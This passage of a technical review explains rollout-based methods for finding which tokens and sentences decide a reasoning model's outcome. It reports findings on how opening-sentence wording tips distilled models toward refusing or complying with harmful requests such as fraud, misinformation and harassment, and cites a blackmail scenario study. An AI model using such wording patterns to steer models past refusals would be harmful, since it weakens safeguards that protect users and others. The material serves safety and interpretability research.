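| Grade-school math problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |
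| Tracking whether a coin is heads up (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |

A high share of change points does not always mean that the model decided partway through. In the last-letter task, the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the final answer, so the change point marks the answer. A refusal curve could break in the same way at the first words of the reply to the user.

Other forks came earlier. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In a grade-school problem, the correct answer, 21, was the most common outcome at the start. Two forks occurred at opening parentheses that introduced unnecessary details such as a unit of measurement. At the second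 fork, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened the parenthesis and $504 if it didn't.

The two tests identify different things. The number of change points and the survival rate had a correlation of about zero across responses, and the coin task had no change points but an average survival of only 0.20. An alternative token that the model did not choose can lead to a different answer without affecting the rest of the base path. A flat outcome curve for a refused request therefore does not rule out unlikely tokens that would have led to compliance. Bigelow and colleagues raise this as a concern for safety testing, since a user might push a model onto a path that ordinary tests never sampled.

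With 30 continuations per token, many small movements in these curves are uncertain. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) later found that most of them disappear with more samples, while a few sharp forks remain.

### Keeping or deleting a cliff token

Ko and colleagues used 100 grade-school math problems from GSM1K, 100 harder problems from MATH500, and all 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition. Each of the seven models wrote one response per problem, and the researchers drew 64 rollouts after every token. A drop counts as a cliff with that many rollouts only if it is at least 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the starting level. They found cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 responses. The rollouts took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors because the computation grows with the square of a response's length.

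To test whether cliff tokens cause failures, the researchers took the incorrect responses that contained one and drew new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token in each. Llama-3.1-8B had 21 such responses on GSM1K. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, was 60% with the token deleted and 23% with it kept. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 23 to 50 percentage points.

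The new rollouts are essential because anyone who picks the biggest drops from thousands of noisy estimates will pick some that are big by chance, and those shrink when measured again. Every cliff had an apparent drop of at least 0.18, but the new gap was smaller than that in about half of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark with data. The results for GSM1K vary widely between models. The last column, which covers all three benchmarks, gives the share of each model's cliff tokens that the model had been almost certain to write.

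| Model | Responses | Success, token deleted | Success, token kept | Gap | Cliffs on near-certain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 48% |
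| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 44% |

The paper also reports that at least one of 64 attempts succeeded in every setting when the token was deleted. This adds little, because a prefix with even a 10% chance of success would fail all 64 attempts only about once in 850 trials. The difference on single attempts is much better evidence, and it shows that some tokens sharply lower the chance of success, most clearly in the Llama models.

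### Three types of cliff, one of them doubtful

Ko and colleagues sort cliffs by how likely the model was to write the token:

- A **deterministic** cliff is the model's first choice, with a probability above 99%.
- An **uncertain** cliff is also the first choice, but the model gave other tokens a real chance.
- A **sampled-off** cliff is a token that was not the first choice and that the sampler drew by chance.

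Deterministic cliffs make up 9% to 48% of all cliffs, depending on the model, and their share rises with model size within the Qwen3 and Llama families. The paper concludes that in larger models, a greater share of failures comes from tokens the model is nearly certain to write, rather than from unlucky sampling.

The averaging rule from earlier sections contradicts this, though the paper does not discuss it. Suppose the model writes a token with probability *P*, and the success probability is $c_t$ after that token and $c_{\text{other}}$, on average, after the alternatives. Then

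$$c_{t-1} - c_t = (1 - P)(c_{\text{other}} - c_t) \le 1 - P$$

If *P* is above 0.99, the true drop is below 0.01, because almost every rollout started before the token writes it anyway. A measured drop of 0.18 must then be almost entirely sampling error, unless restarting the text at that point changed the model's behavior. This applies to about 207 of the 709 cliffs, based on the shares reported in the paper. Sampling error would also explain why the three models with the most deterministic cliffs have the three smallest gaps in the table above.

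The other two types are consistent with the rule, sampled-off cliffs most clearly. When the researchers replaced each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the model's first choice, the success probability rose in 15 cases. Uncertain cliffs make up 25% to 42% of each model's cliffs. In the three models for which the paper gives figures, their average probability was between 56% and 63%, so a token can lower the chance of success and still be the model's most likely choice.

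The forks in GPT-3.5 were not unusually improbable tokens either. Bigelow and colleagues found a slight positive correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point. In one physics question, the model settled the outcome by writing "9" (54% probability) instead of "8" (29%).

The inequality implies that a token that moves the outcome by 0.2 or more, in either direction, can have a probability of at most 0.8. The alternatives to a pivotal token must therefore have a combined probability of at least 0.2, but a token with likely alternatives need not be pivotal. This matters because some researchers use the term "forking token" differently. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) applies it to tokens with high entropy, where the model spread its probability over several options. Measuring entropy requires no rollouts, so it takes far less compute, but the options may all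 lead to the same outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", which counts as a fork by entropy but would not by rollouts. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution. A trace about a borderline request will likewise contain many uncertain word choices that have no effect on whether the model refuses.

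Ko and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B favor the same tokens by giving each model the text leading up to the other's cliffs. At deterministic cliffs, both models nearly always had the same first choice, which Ko and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared bias in the model family. Since those cliffs are probably noise, the agreement may only show that both models assign high probability to the same obvious continuations. The models agreed less often at the other types of cliff. For example, 24 of the smaller model's 52 uncertain cliffs were not the larger model's first choice. The researchers compared only the probability of each token, not its effect on success, so the test does not establish whether a cliff for one model is also a cliff for the other.

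### Errors and recoveries

A cliff token can be a mistake in itself. In one response, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 while factoring 1,092. The success probability fell sharply at that token, and the final answer was wrong.

Often, though, the token is not an error. When Qwen3-4B solved an AIME problem, its success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The arithmetic mistake, a miscalculated value of 443, occurred at neither token. Abdin and colleagues found that pivotal tokens are often valid choices that lead the model toward a method it handles less reliably. For one equation, the model could correctly multiply both sides by each denominator in turn or cross-multiply directly, but it was more likely to succeed by cross-multiplying.

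Responses can also recover from these drops. In the AIME example, the model later wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, the success probability rose to 0.80, and the answer was right. Of the 358 responses with at least one cliff, 47.2% had more than one and 32.4% still ended correctly. Some of these recoveries must be from cliffs that were never real, so the true recovery rate is probably lower. But some recovery is inevitable, since at a success probability of 0.34 about a third of continuations still succeed.

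*Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) uses the term "critical token" for a point of no return. In the version that Ko and colleagues tested, no rollout succeeds after a critical token, and the success probability stays below 5% for the rest of the response. In 18 of their 19 comparisons, restarting before the first cliff token rescued more responses than restarting before the critical token. A model's chance of success has often been low for some time before it reaches a critical token.

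A point in a trace can therefore be decisive without being an error, an improbable token or an irreversible step. This makes it unreliable to look for what moved the outcome by reading for the place where the reasoning seems to turn toward or away from refusal. The probability of compliance could fall at an ordinary, likely word several sentences before the trace mentions a rule, and could rise again later. A measured drop also does not show that the model reasoned badly at that point or that the token was related to safety.

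### Training on single tokens

Abdin and colleagues used pivotal tokens for direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that normally compares two complete responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. When whole responses are compared, much of the training signal is wasted or misdirected. In the GPT-4o example, the whole solution would count as the better response, so training would favor "(a)" even though that token had lowered the chance of success.

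In the single-token version, the prompt is the question plus the response up to the pivotal token. The pair is one token *a* that raises the success probability and one token *r* that lowers it. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from *r* to *a*.

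After this round of training, phi-4's score rose from 47.3 to 53.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.1 to 80.5 on the MATH benchmark. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, fell from 66.2 to 63.0. A second round used full responses ranked by GPT-4o. The model scored 52.4 on GPQA with only that round and 56.1 with both. Abdin and colleagues did not train a model on complete responses to the same questions, so the results don't show that the choice of single tokens alone caused the gains.

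The results also provide almost no evidence about refusal. Of roughly 250,000 pairs in the single-token round, only 3,000 concerned safety or questions whose answers the model did not know. The rest covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The search requires a known correct answer, so the safety pairs probably did not come from it. None of the benchmarks the report tracks across rounds measures refusal.

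Ko and colleagues trained three models in the same way on each type of cliff separately, using problems from the GSM8K training set. They paired each cliff token with alternatives that did not cause a drop, taken from the model's ten most likely tokens. Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems changed as follows.

| Model | Before training | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
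| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

The paper attributes the weak results for deterministic cliffs to the model's near-certainty about those tokens, whose average probability fell by at most 0.06 percentage points in training. If most deterministic cliffs are sampling errors, the model also had little to learn from them. The deterministic sets were smaller, too. When the researchers cut all three sets to the same size, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs still gave better results in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, but deterministic cliffs did best on GSM8K in Llama-3.2-1B.

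## Scoring the importance of a sentence

Token-level searches require too much compute for most reasoning traces. The mathematical traces in *Thought Anchors* average 4,208 tokens, so 100 rollouts after every token would take about 420,000 rollouts per trace, 29 times as many as after every sentence. Sentences are also easier to study. As Bogdan and colleagues point out, a sentence often states a single proposition. Researchers can therefore label it by its role in the reasoning, compare it with what the model might have written in its place, and look for it again later in the trace, but can do little of this with a token such as an opening parenthesis.

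A sentence's jump is the sum of the jumps of its tokens, so it does not show which word moved the outcome. Ko and colleagues missed most cliff tokens when they used 32-token blocks, and these sentences are nearly as long, averaging about 29 tokens.

A single token can have as much effect as a whole sentence. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced two distilled models to begin their traces with one to eight tokens of safety-related text, then measured how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful requests. With no forced opening, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave unsafe replies to 37.4% of the requests. The rate fell to 4.5% with a single token such as "Safety" and to 10.5% with the eight-token sentence "Let's think about safety first." For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the corresponding rates were 49.2%, 20.1% and 24.6%. These models rarely open that way on their own, and most of their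 traces start with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the trace ends in refusal. The experiment therefore shows that one token can be enough to change the outcome, but not that one token usually determines it in an ordinary trace.

Researchers can combine the two levels by scoring sentences first, then resampling from every token in the few sentences with large jumps. At 100 rollouts per token, a 29-token sentence takes 2,900 more rollouts. This method still misses any sentence in which opposite jumps cancel out.

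### Three measures

Bogdan and colleagues define three scores for a sentence. Each one compares two distributions of final answers, one without the sentence and one with it, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence measures the average extra surprise of an observer who expects outcomes to follow *Q* when they actually follow *P*, compared with one who expects *P*. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping the distributions can change the value. If *P* is 60% compliance and *Q* is 20%, the divergence is 0.38, but with the two swapped it is 0.33.

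**Forced-answer importance** measures how much a sentence changes the distribution of answers the model gives when its trace is cut short. The researchers cut the trace just before sentence *i*, added the opening words of a final-answer statement, and had the model complete the answer 100 times. They did the same with the trace cut just after sentence *i*. If $F_i$ is the distribution of forced answers after sentence *i*, the score is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F_{i-1} \,\|\, F_i)$.

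**Resampling importance** uses full rollouts instead. The score for sentence *i* is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R_{i-1} \,\|\, R_i)$, where $R_i$ is the distribution of final answers from the prefix that ends with sentence *i*.

**Counterfactual importance** adds a filter. A rollout that starts just before sentence *i* may begin with nearly the same sentence again, and such a rollout reveals little about what happens without it. The researchers therefore keep only the rollouts whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original. With $R_{i-1}^{\neq}$ for the distribution of answers in those rollouts,

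$$\text{counterfactual importance} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R_{i-1}^{\neq} \,\|\, R_i)$$

The filter needs no extra rollouts, only a way to compare sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences in the dataset. Because the threshold is the median, about half of all replacements count as different, although the share varies from sentence to sentence.

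### Planning, backtracking and computation

The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and selected ten problems of intermediate difficulty. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, giving 20 traces, and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. They scored only the sentences before the model converged, meaning that more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

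GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Active computation, such as algebra or arithmetic, was the largest at 32.7% of sentences. Plan generation made up 15.5%, and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, made up 14.0%. Among the common categories, plan generation and uncertainty management had the highest average counterfactual importance, while active computation had the highest average forced-answer importance.

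One trace in the paper shows why the measures disagree. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19 because the first bit is zero and does not count. The chance of a correct answer declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose steeply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. Sentence 13 contains no calculation, so the forced-answer score misses its importance. That score tends to be higher for the calculations that followed, which the model would probably have carried out in any rollout that included the proposal.

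The ranking of categories held when Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they used the same ten problems. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found a partly different ranking. They split responses at blank lines, drew 50 rollouts per step, and looked for steps that changed the probability of the response's own final answer by more than 0.1. In correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, such steps were most common in uncertainty management and active computation. In incorrect answers, they were most common where the model stated its final answer, a category with very low counterfactual importance in *Thought Anchors*. A small model may often miscalculate on hard problems, so it might not repeat a correct calculation when resampled. The studies also used different problems, units and scores, so planning may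 not be as important across all mathematics, and neither study tested refusal.

Reading the trace is a poor substitute for rollouts. Du and colleagues describe a geometry solution in which the model twice checked whether it had made an error in setting up the problem. The first check left the probability of its final answer unchanged, and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When they asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, the best one scored about one-ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the rollouts.

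### A refusal scored by every measure

The following example uses invented numbers. A user makes a borderline request in the fraud category. Midway through the trace, the model writes sentence A, a plan to check the request against the rules on fraud. The next sentence, B, contains the relevant rule and the conclusion that the request breaks it. The trace ends in refusal.

A researcher draws 100 full rollouts from each prefix. From the prefix that ends just before A, 60 of the 100 rollouts comply. Of these 100 rollouts, 40 begin with a sentence close in meaning to A, and 8 of those comply. The other 60 begin differently, and 52 of those comply. When the prefix includes A, 20 of 100 rollouts comply. Of these 100 rollouts, 95 begin with a sentence close in meaning to B, and 15 of those comply. The other five begin differently, and all five comply. When the prefix includes both A and B, 16 of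 100 rollouts comply.

The researcher also ends the trace at each cut to force an immediate reply. Compliance is 70% before A, 65% after A and 10% after B.

| Sentence and measure | Compliance without it | Compliance with it | KL divergence | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, forced answer | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| A, resampling | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| A, counterfactual | 0.87 | 0.20 | 1.03 | −0.67 |
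| B, forced answer | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.89 | −0.55 |
| B, resampling | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| B, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.83 | −0.84 |

The signed difference is the compliance probability with the sentence minus the probability without it. For full rollouts with no filter, it equals the jump described in earlier sections.

The forced-answer score picks out B and the resampling score picks out A, as in the base-16 problem. Counterfactual importance is high for both, and higher for B. To see why, let *w* be the share of replacements close in meaning to the original sentence. If those replacements lead to compliance as often as the original does, the averaging rule gives

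$$\text{jump} = (1 - w) \times \text{signed counterfactual difference}$$

For A, *w* is 0.4, and 0.6 × −0.67 is −0.40. For B, *w* is 0.95, and 0.05 × −0.84 is about −0.04. The jump at B is small because the model would have written something like B anyway. An appendix to *Thought Anchors* suggests that resampling importance may overestimate sentences whose replacements mostly repeat them, but this equation implies that, apart from sampling noise, it underestimates them.

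B is therefore needed for the refusal, but its appearance barely changes the chance of refusal. Du and colleagues make the same distinction for a model that reliably evaluates a logical expression, since a step in the evaluation can be logically necessary without changing the chance of success.

A jump near zero can thus mean either that the sentence only restates a decision or that it is a necessary step the model was nearly certain to take. Counterfactual importance can distinguish these cases. If the rollouts without a sentence like B had also ended in refusal, B would have been a restatement.

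However, the evidence for B comes from only five rollouts. If four had complied instead of all five, B's counterfactual importance would have been 1.00 instead of 1.83. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original, which is common for sentences the model is nearly certain to write. Even when a replacement does differ, the model may still express the original idea a few sentences later.

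### From one sentence to another

Final answers are not the only outcome that rollouts can measure. Bogdan and colleagues also score the effect of a sentence *S* on a later sentence *L*:

$$\text{importance}(S \to L) = P(L \text{ appears} \mid S \text{ kept}) - P(L \text{ appears} \mid S \text{ replaced})$$

*L* counts as appearing in a rollout if any sentence there has a similarity of at least 0.8 to *L*. *S* counts as replaced only if the new sentence passes the meaning filter. A positive score means *S* makes *L* more likely.

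In one trace, the model was counting how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability of a later sentence that began that count. A remark that the difference seemed large raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through its steps again. Scores can also be negative. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered by 0.22 the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place.

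In the fraud example, suppose only 9 of the 60 rollouts in which A had been replaced included a sentence like B. With A kept, 95 of 100 did, so A's effect on B is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. This high score, together with B's high counterfactual importance, suggests that A led to the refusal mainly by leading to B. It doesn't prove this, because the score covers every route from A to B, including those through sentences in between, and A could also affect the outcome without B.

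### Signed difference and KL divergence

KL divergence suits questions with many possible answers. With only two outcomes, the compliance probability describes the whole distribution, and subtracting one probability from another shows whether compliance rose or fell, which KL divergence does not.

The most important information lost in KL divergence is the direction of a sentence's effect. In the fraud example, sentence A lowered compliance from 0.6 to 0.2 and had a resampling importance of 0.38. A sentence that raised compliance from 0.4 to 0.8 would also score 0.38, so a ranking by KL divergence would list the two side by side, although one pushes toward refusal and the other away from it. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, which applies resampling to legal reasoning, scores a sentence by whether resampling it switches the verdict between guilty and innocent. Counting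 switches also loses the direction unless the count records which way each one went.

KL divergence measures how much a sentence changes the model's output distribution, but not the direction of the change. This is harmless when the direction is known in advance. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses KL divergence to score the steps of worked solutions, assuming that every step is correct and that adding a correct step never lowers the model's accuracy. The direction isn't known in advance for a trace about a borderline request, where any sentence can raise or lower the probability of compliance.

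KL divergence is also infinite when an outcome occurs in *P* but never in *Q*. This often happens with refusals, because late in the trace there may be no compliant rollouts left. If 60 of 100 rollouts comply without a sentence and none of 100 comply with it, the score is infinite. Adding a small constant to every count avoids this, but the score then depends on the constant. It is 2.5 with a constant of 0.5 and 4.9 with a constant of 0.01. The signed difference is about −0.6 with either constant.

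Reversing the order of the distributions does not solve the problem. The multimodal paper compares the distribution after a step with the one before it, the opposite of the order in *Thought Anchors*. With this order, the sentence that ended all compliance would have a finite score of 0.92. But sentence B would have an infinite counterfactual score, because none of its five different replacements led to refusal, while most of the rollouts that kept it ended in refusal.

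Even when it is finite, KL divergence gives more weight to changes near the extremes. A fall in compliance from 0.11 to 0.01 scores 0.17, while an equal fall from 0.55 to 0.45 scores 0.02. This weighting is reasonable if you care about rare compliance, since one compliant answer in a hundred is very different from one in nine. But it makes scores hard to compare along a trace, and unlike jumps, the scores do not add up to the total change from start to finish.

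Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of score in *Thought Branches*. For a blackmail scenario, they sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and scored sentences by KL divergence. For Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to invite a job applicant to an interview, they used the signed change in the probability of "yes", which they said they could do because the decision was binary. They grouped similar sentences from many traces and averaged the changes within each group. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified were among the most common of those that strongly favored rejection. An unsigned score would not have shown which decision these sentences favored.

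Signed differences also work with more than two outcomes. If a judge separates refusals, partial answers and full answers, researchers can report the change in each. This avoids a problem raised by Du and colleagues: KL divergence can be high merely because probability moved between answers that do not matter to the question. In mathematics, a sentence that shifts the model from one wrong answer to another has a high KL divergence even though accuracy hasn't changed.

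### Where the meaning filter fails for refusal

The meaning filter and the equation relating the jump to the counterfactual difference both rely on the assumption that sentences close in meaning have similar effects. This is plausible for a calculation, where two wordings of one step usually lead to the same result, but doubtful for refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues found opening sentences that nearly paraphrase each other but lead to opposite outcomes. Neither they nor Bogdan and colleagues discuss what this implies for the filter, so the argument that follows is an inference from their results.

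Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trace opens with a particular restatement of the request, and that all 100 rollouts that keep this opening end in refusal. Another 100 rollouts start from the prompt alone.

| First sentence of the rollout | Rollouts | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Close in meaning to the original, same framing | 30 | 0 |
| Close in meaning to the original, slightly different framing | 40 | 38 |
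| Different in meaning | 30 | 3 |

A slight change in the opening's framing would have raised the chance of compliance from 0% to 95%, but the filter discards the first two rows, which contain the rollouts that show this. It compares the original only with the third row. Compliance is 10% without the original sentence and 0% with it, and this signed difference of −0.10 makes the opening seem to matter little. The unfiltered difference is −0.41, about four times as large, whereas filtering normally increases the difference.

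The filter is also likely to leave the least data for opening sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences setting up the problem had relatively few replacements that counted as different, and a sentence restating a user's request plays the same role. Setting the cutoff at the median of a new dataset may not help. If most replacements restate the request, the median may fall among the paraphrases, and the cutoff would then separate them by incidental wording.

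Neither paper reports whether an embedding model would rate such openings as more than 0.8 similar, so how often this happens is unknown. The risk extends beyond openings, because an embedding model may also rate "this breaks the rule" as similar to "this does not break the rule". The sentence-to-sentence score would then count a sentence in which the model decides that a rule doesn't apply as a repeat of the sentence in which it applied the rule.

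For refusal, the signed, unfiltered jump is therefore the safest main score, because it requires no judgment about which sentences mean the same thing. Researchers who also want the counterfactual comparison can report the compliance rate separately for close and different replacements, with the number of rollouts in each group. In the example, the model complies in 38 of 70 rollouts with close replacements and in none with the original sentence. This difference would show that the close replacements are not equivalent to the original.

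A rate of 38 in 70 could still have two causes. Each close replacement might lead to compliance about half the time, or some might nearly always lead to it and others never. One rollout per replacement can't distinguish these cases, but 15 rollouts from each of 20 replacements would. That takes 300 rollouts, which is feasible for the few sentences with large jumps. If the outcome varies much more between replacements than among rollouts from the same replacement, it depends on the sentence's wording, and researchers can compare the wordings to see what distinguishes them.

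## Where in the trace refusal is settled

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled refusals sentence by sentence. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the trace often settled the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome stayed uncertain for longer and was settled gradually. An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, concluded that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's decisions to refuse were made inside the trace rather than before it.

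### Which prompts the experiment covers

The researchers wanted prompts whose outcome depended on the trace. Their variance test had scored five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. They kept a prompt if the standard deviation of all its scores was at least 0.43 and the average standard deviation within a trace was at most 0.03. They chose thresholds strict enough to isolate cases where the trace mattered, but loose enough to leave every model at least 32 prompts. They then drew 32 of the qualifying prompts at random for each model.

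The second condition is very strict. If one of the five answers after a trace complies fully and the other four refuse, that trace has a standard deviation of 0.4. Even if the other four traces show no variation, the average over the five traces is 0.08, so the prompt fails. In a qualifying prompt, the answers after nearly every trace must therefore agree with each other, apart from small differences in score. A prompt with five such traces meets the first condition only if the traces split almost evenly between compliance and refusal.

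| Traces that lead to compliance | Standard deviation of all scores | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 | No |
| 1 or 4 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 or 3 | 0.49 | Yes |

There are rare exceptions, such as when one trace fails to finish and a split of one to three narrowly passes at 0.433. The paper lists trace scores for six of the selected prompts, and for each, two or three traces led to compliance.

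The results therefore describe borderline prompts, which are uncommon in some models. GPT-OSS-20B had an average standard deviation of 0.045 over 2,446 prompts. Each qualifying prompt has a standard deviation of at least 0.43, so at most 256 prompts, about a tenth, can have qualified. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 49% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The selection also largely determines both ends of the curves, so only the path between them is a finding. The spread of outcomes must be large before the first sentence and close to zero after the last.

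### A sharp fall and a slow one

The researchers drew ten rollouts from each prefix and computed the standard deviation of their scores. They then averaged this standard deviation over the 32 prompts at each relative position in the trace, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average fell sharply early in the trace and stayed low, often collapsing after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more slowly over the whole trace. The paper also shows the average score along individual traces for three prompts per model. The R1-Distill-Llama-8B traces mostly settled on refusal or compliance early, while the GPT-OSS-20B traces tended to shift gradually.

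Standard deviation is an awkward measure of when refusal is settled. A sentence that cuts the compliance probability from 0.5 to 0.1 nearly settles refusal, but it lowers the standard deviation only from 0.50 to 0.30. A sentence that cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 reverses the likely outcome and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A curve of standard deviations therefore tends to make decisions look later and more gradual than they are, so the early collapse in R1-Distill-Llama-8B is more convincing than the slow decline in GPT-OSS-20B.

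### The opening sentence

To examine the early collapse, Yamaguchi and colleagues made R1-Distill-Llama-8B start new traces with opening sentences it had written, and drew 15 rollouts from each. They then repeated the test with the same sentences in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

One request, in the misinformation category, gave the clearest result. These are the average scores, where 0 is refusal and 1 is full compliance.

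| Start of the opening sentence | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so I need to create …" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "Okay, so I need to figure out how to create …" | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| "Okay, so the user is asking me to create …" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with one later verb changed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four sentences restate the request without mentioning rules or harm. The first two present the task as the model's own, and the last two describe what a user has asked for. The last two led to refusal every time in both models. The first two always led to compliance in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but had mixed results in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the score of 0.60 and standard deviation of 0.51 are consistent with nine full answers and six refusals.

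The paper reports 28 openings from six prompts. Nine of them state that a user or "someone" is asking for something, and all nine fit the pattern, with scores from 0.00 to 0.07 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.00 to 0.15 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The pattern has many exceptions among openings that adopt the task or mention the request only in passing, which can have almost any score.

| Category of request | Part of the opening sentence | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
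|---|---|---|---|
| Political falsehood | "I need to create" | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Political falsehood | "I need to help this person create" | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Political falsehood | "I'm trying to help this user who wants" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fraud | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Fraud | "I need to figure out how to" | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Harassment | "I need to come up with some comments" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
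| Harassment | "I need to figure out how to respond to the user's request" | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Environmental terrorism | "I've been given this task" | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Environmental terrorism | "I'm trying to figure out how to approach this query" | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Several of these fit a looser rule, that the model is more likely to refuse if the opening refers to another person who wants something. A trace that starts with a requester may go on to consider whether to help, while one that starts with a topic may just explore it. The fraud openings do not fit even this rule. Neither mentions a requester, yet the model complied less after taking on the task in the first person than after wondering how a third party might do it. A rule found by reading 28 sentences also needs to be tested on new ones, which the paper does not do.

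### How much the first sentence settles

Variance can be split by opening just as it can by trace, and the first sentence's share is the variance between openings divided by the total variance. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the four openings on misinformation average 0.34. The variance between them is 0.12 and the total is 0.23, so the first sentence accounts for 54% of the variance.

This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives shares from 51% to 84% for the six prompts, with an average of 64%. Sampling noise raises these figures slightly. The six prompts were also chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the share for a typical borderline prompt may be lower.

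A single sentence that accounts for about two thirds of the variance is still remarkable in a trace with dozens of sentences. But 12 of the 28 openings had an average score between 0.1 and 0.9, so the outcome was often still undecided after the opening. The claim in the paper's abstract that the opening sentence "can fully determine" refusal is accurate for only some openings.

For two of the prompts, on identity theft and political falsehood, the paper reports how each full trace ended. If it lists the openings in the same order as the traces, as it appears to, then all ten openings match the outcomes of their traces, with scores below 0.5 for traces that led to refusal and above 0.5 for those that led to compliance. One opening from a trace that led to refusal scored 0.32, so about a third of new traces from it would have complied, and later sentences must have moved the original trace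 the rest of the way to refusal.

### The same openings in a second model

Across the 28 openings, the average scores in the two models have a correlation of 0.95. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied more than the other model after 20 of the openings and less after only three, but the openings ranked in much the same order. The openings came from one model and had nearly the same effect in another, which is good evidence that the effects are not specific to one model's weights.

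Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs they were trained to imitate. The test cannot confirm this because it included no model with a different teacher. If Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-20B had responded to the same 28 sentences in the same way, a shared teacher would not be needed to explain the match. The researchers acknowledge that they also did not try openings from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in R1-Distill-Llama-8B or test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

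### Is the decline in GPT-OSS-20B really gradual?

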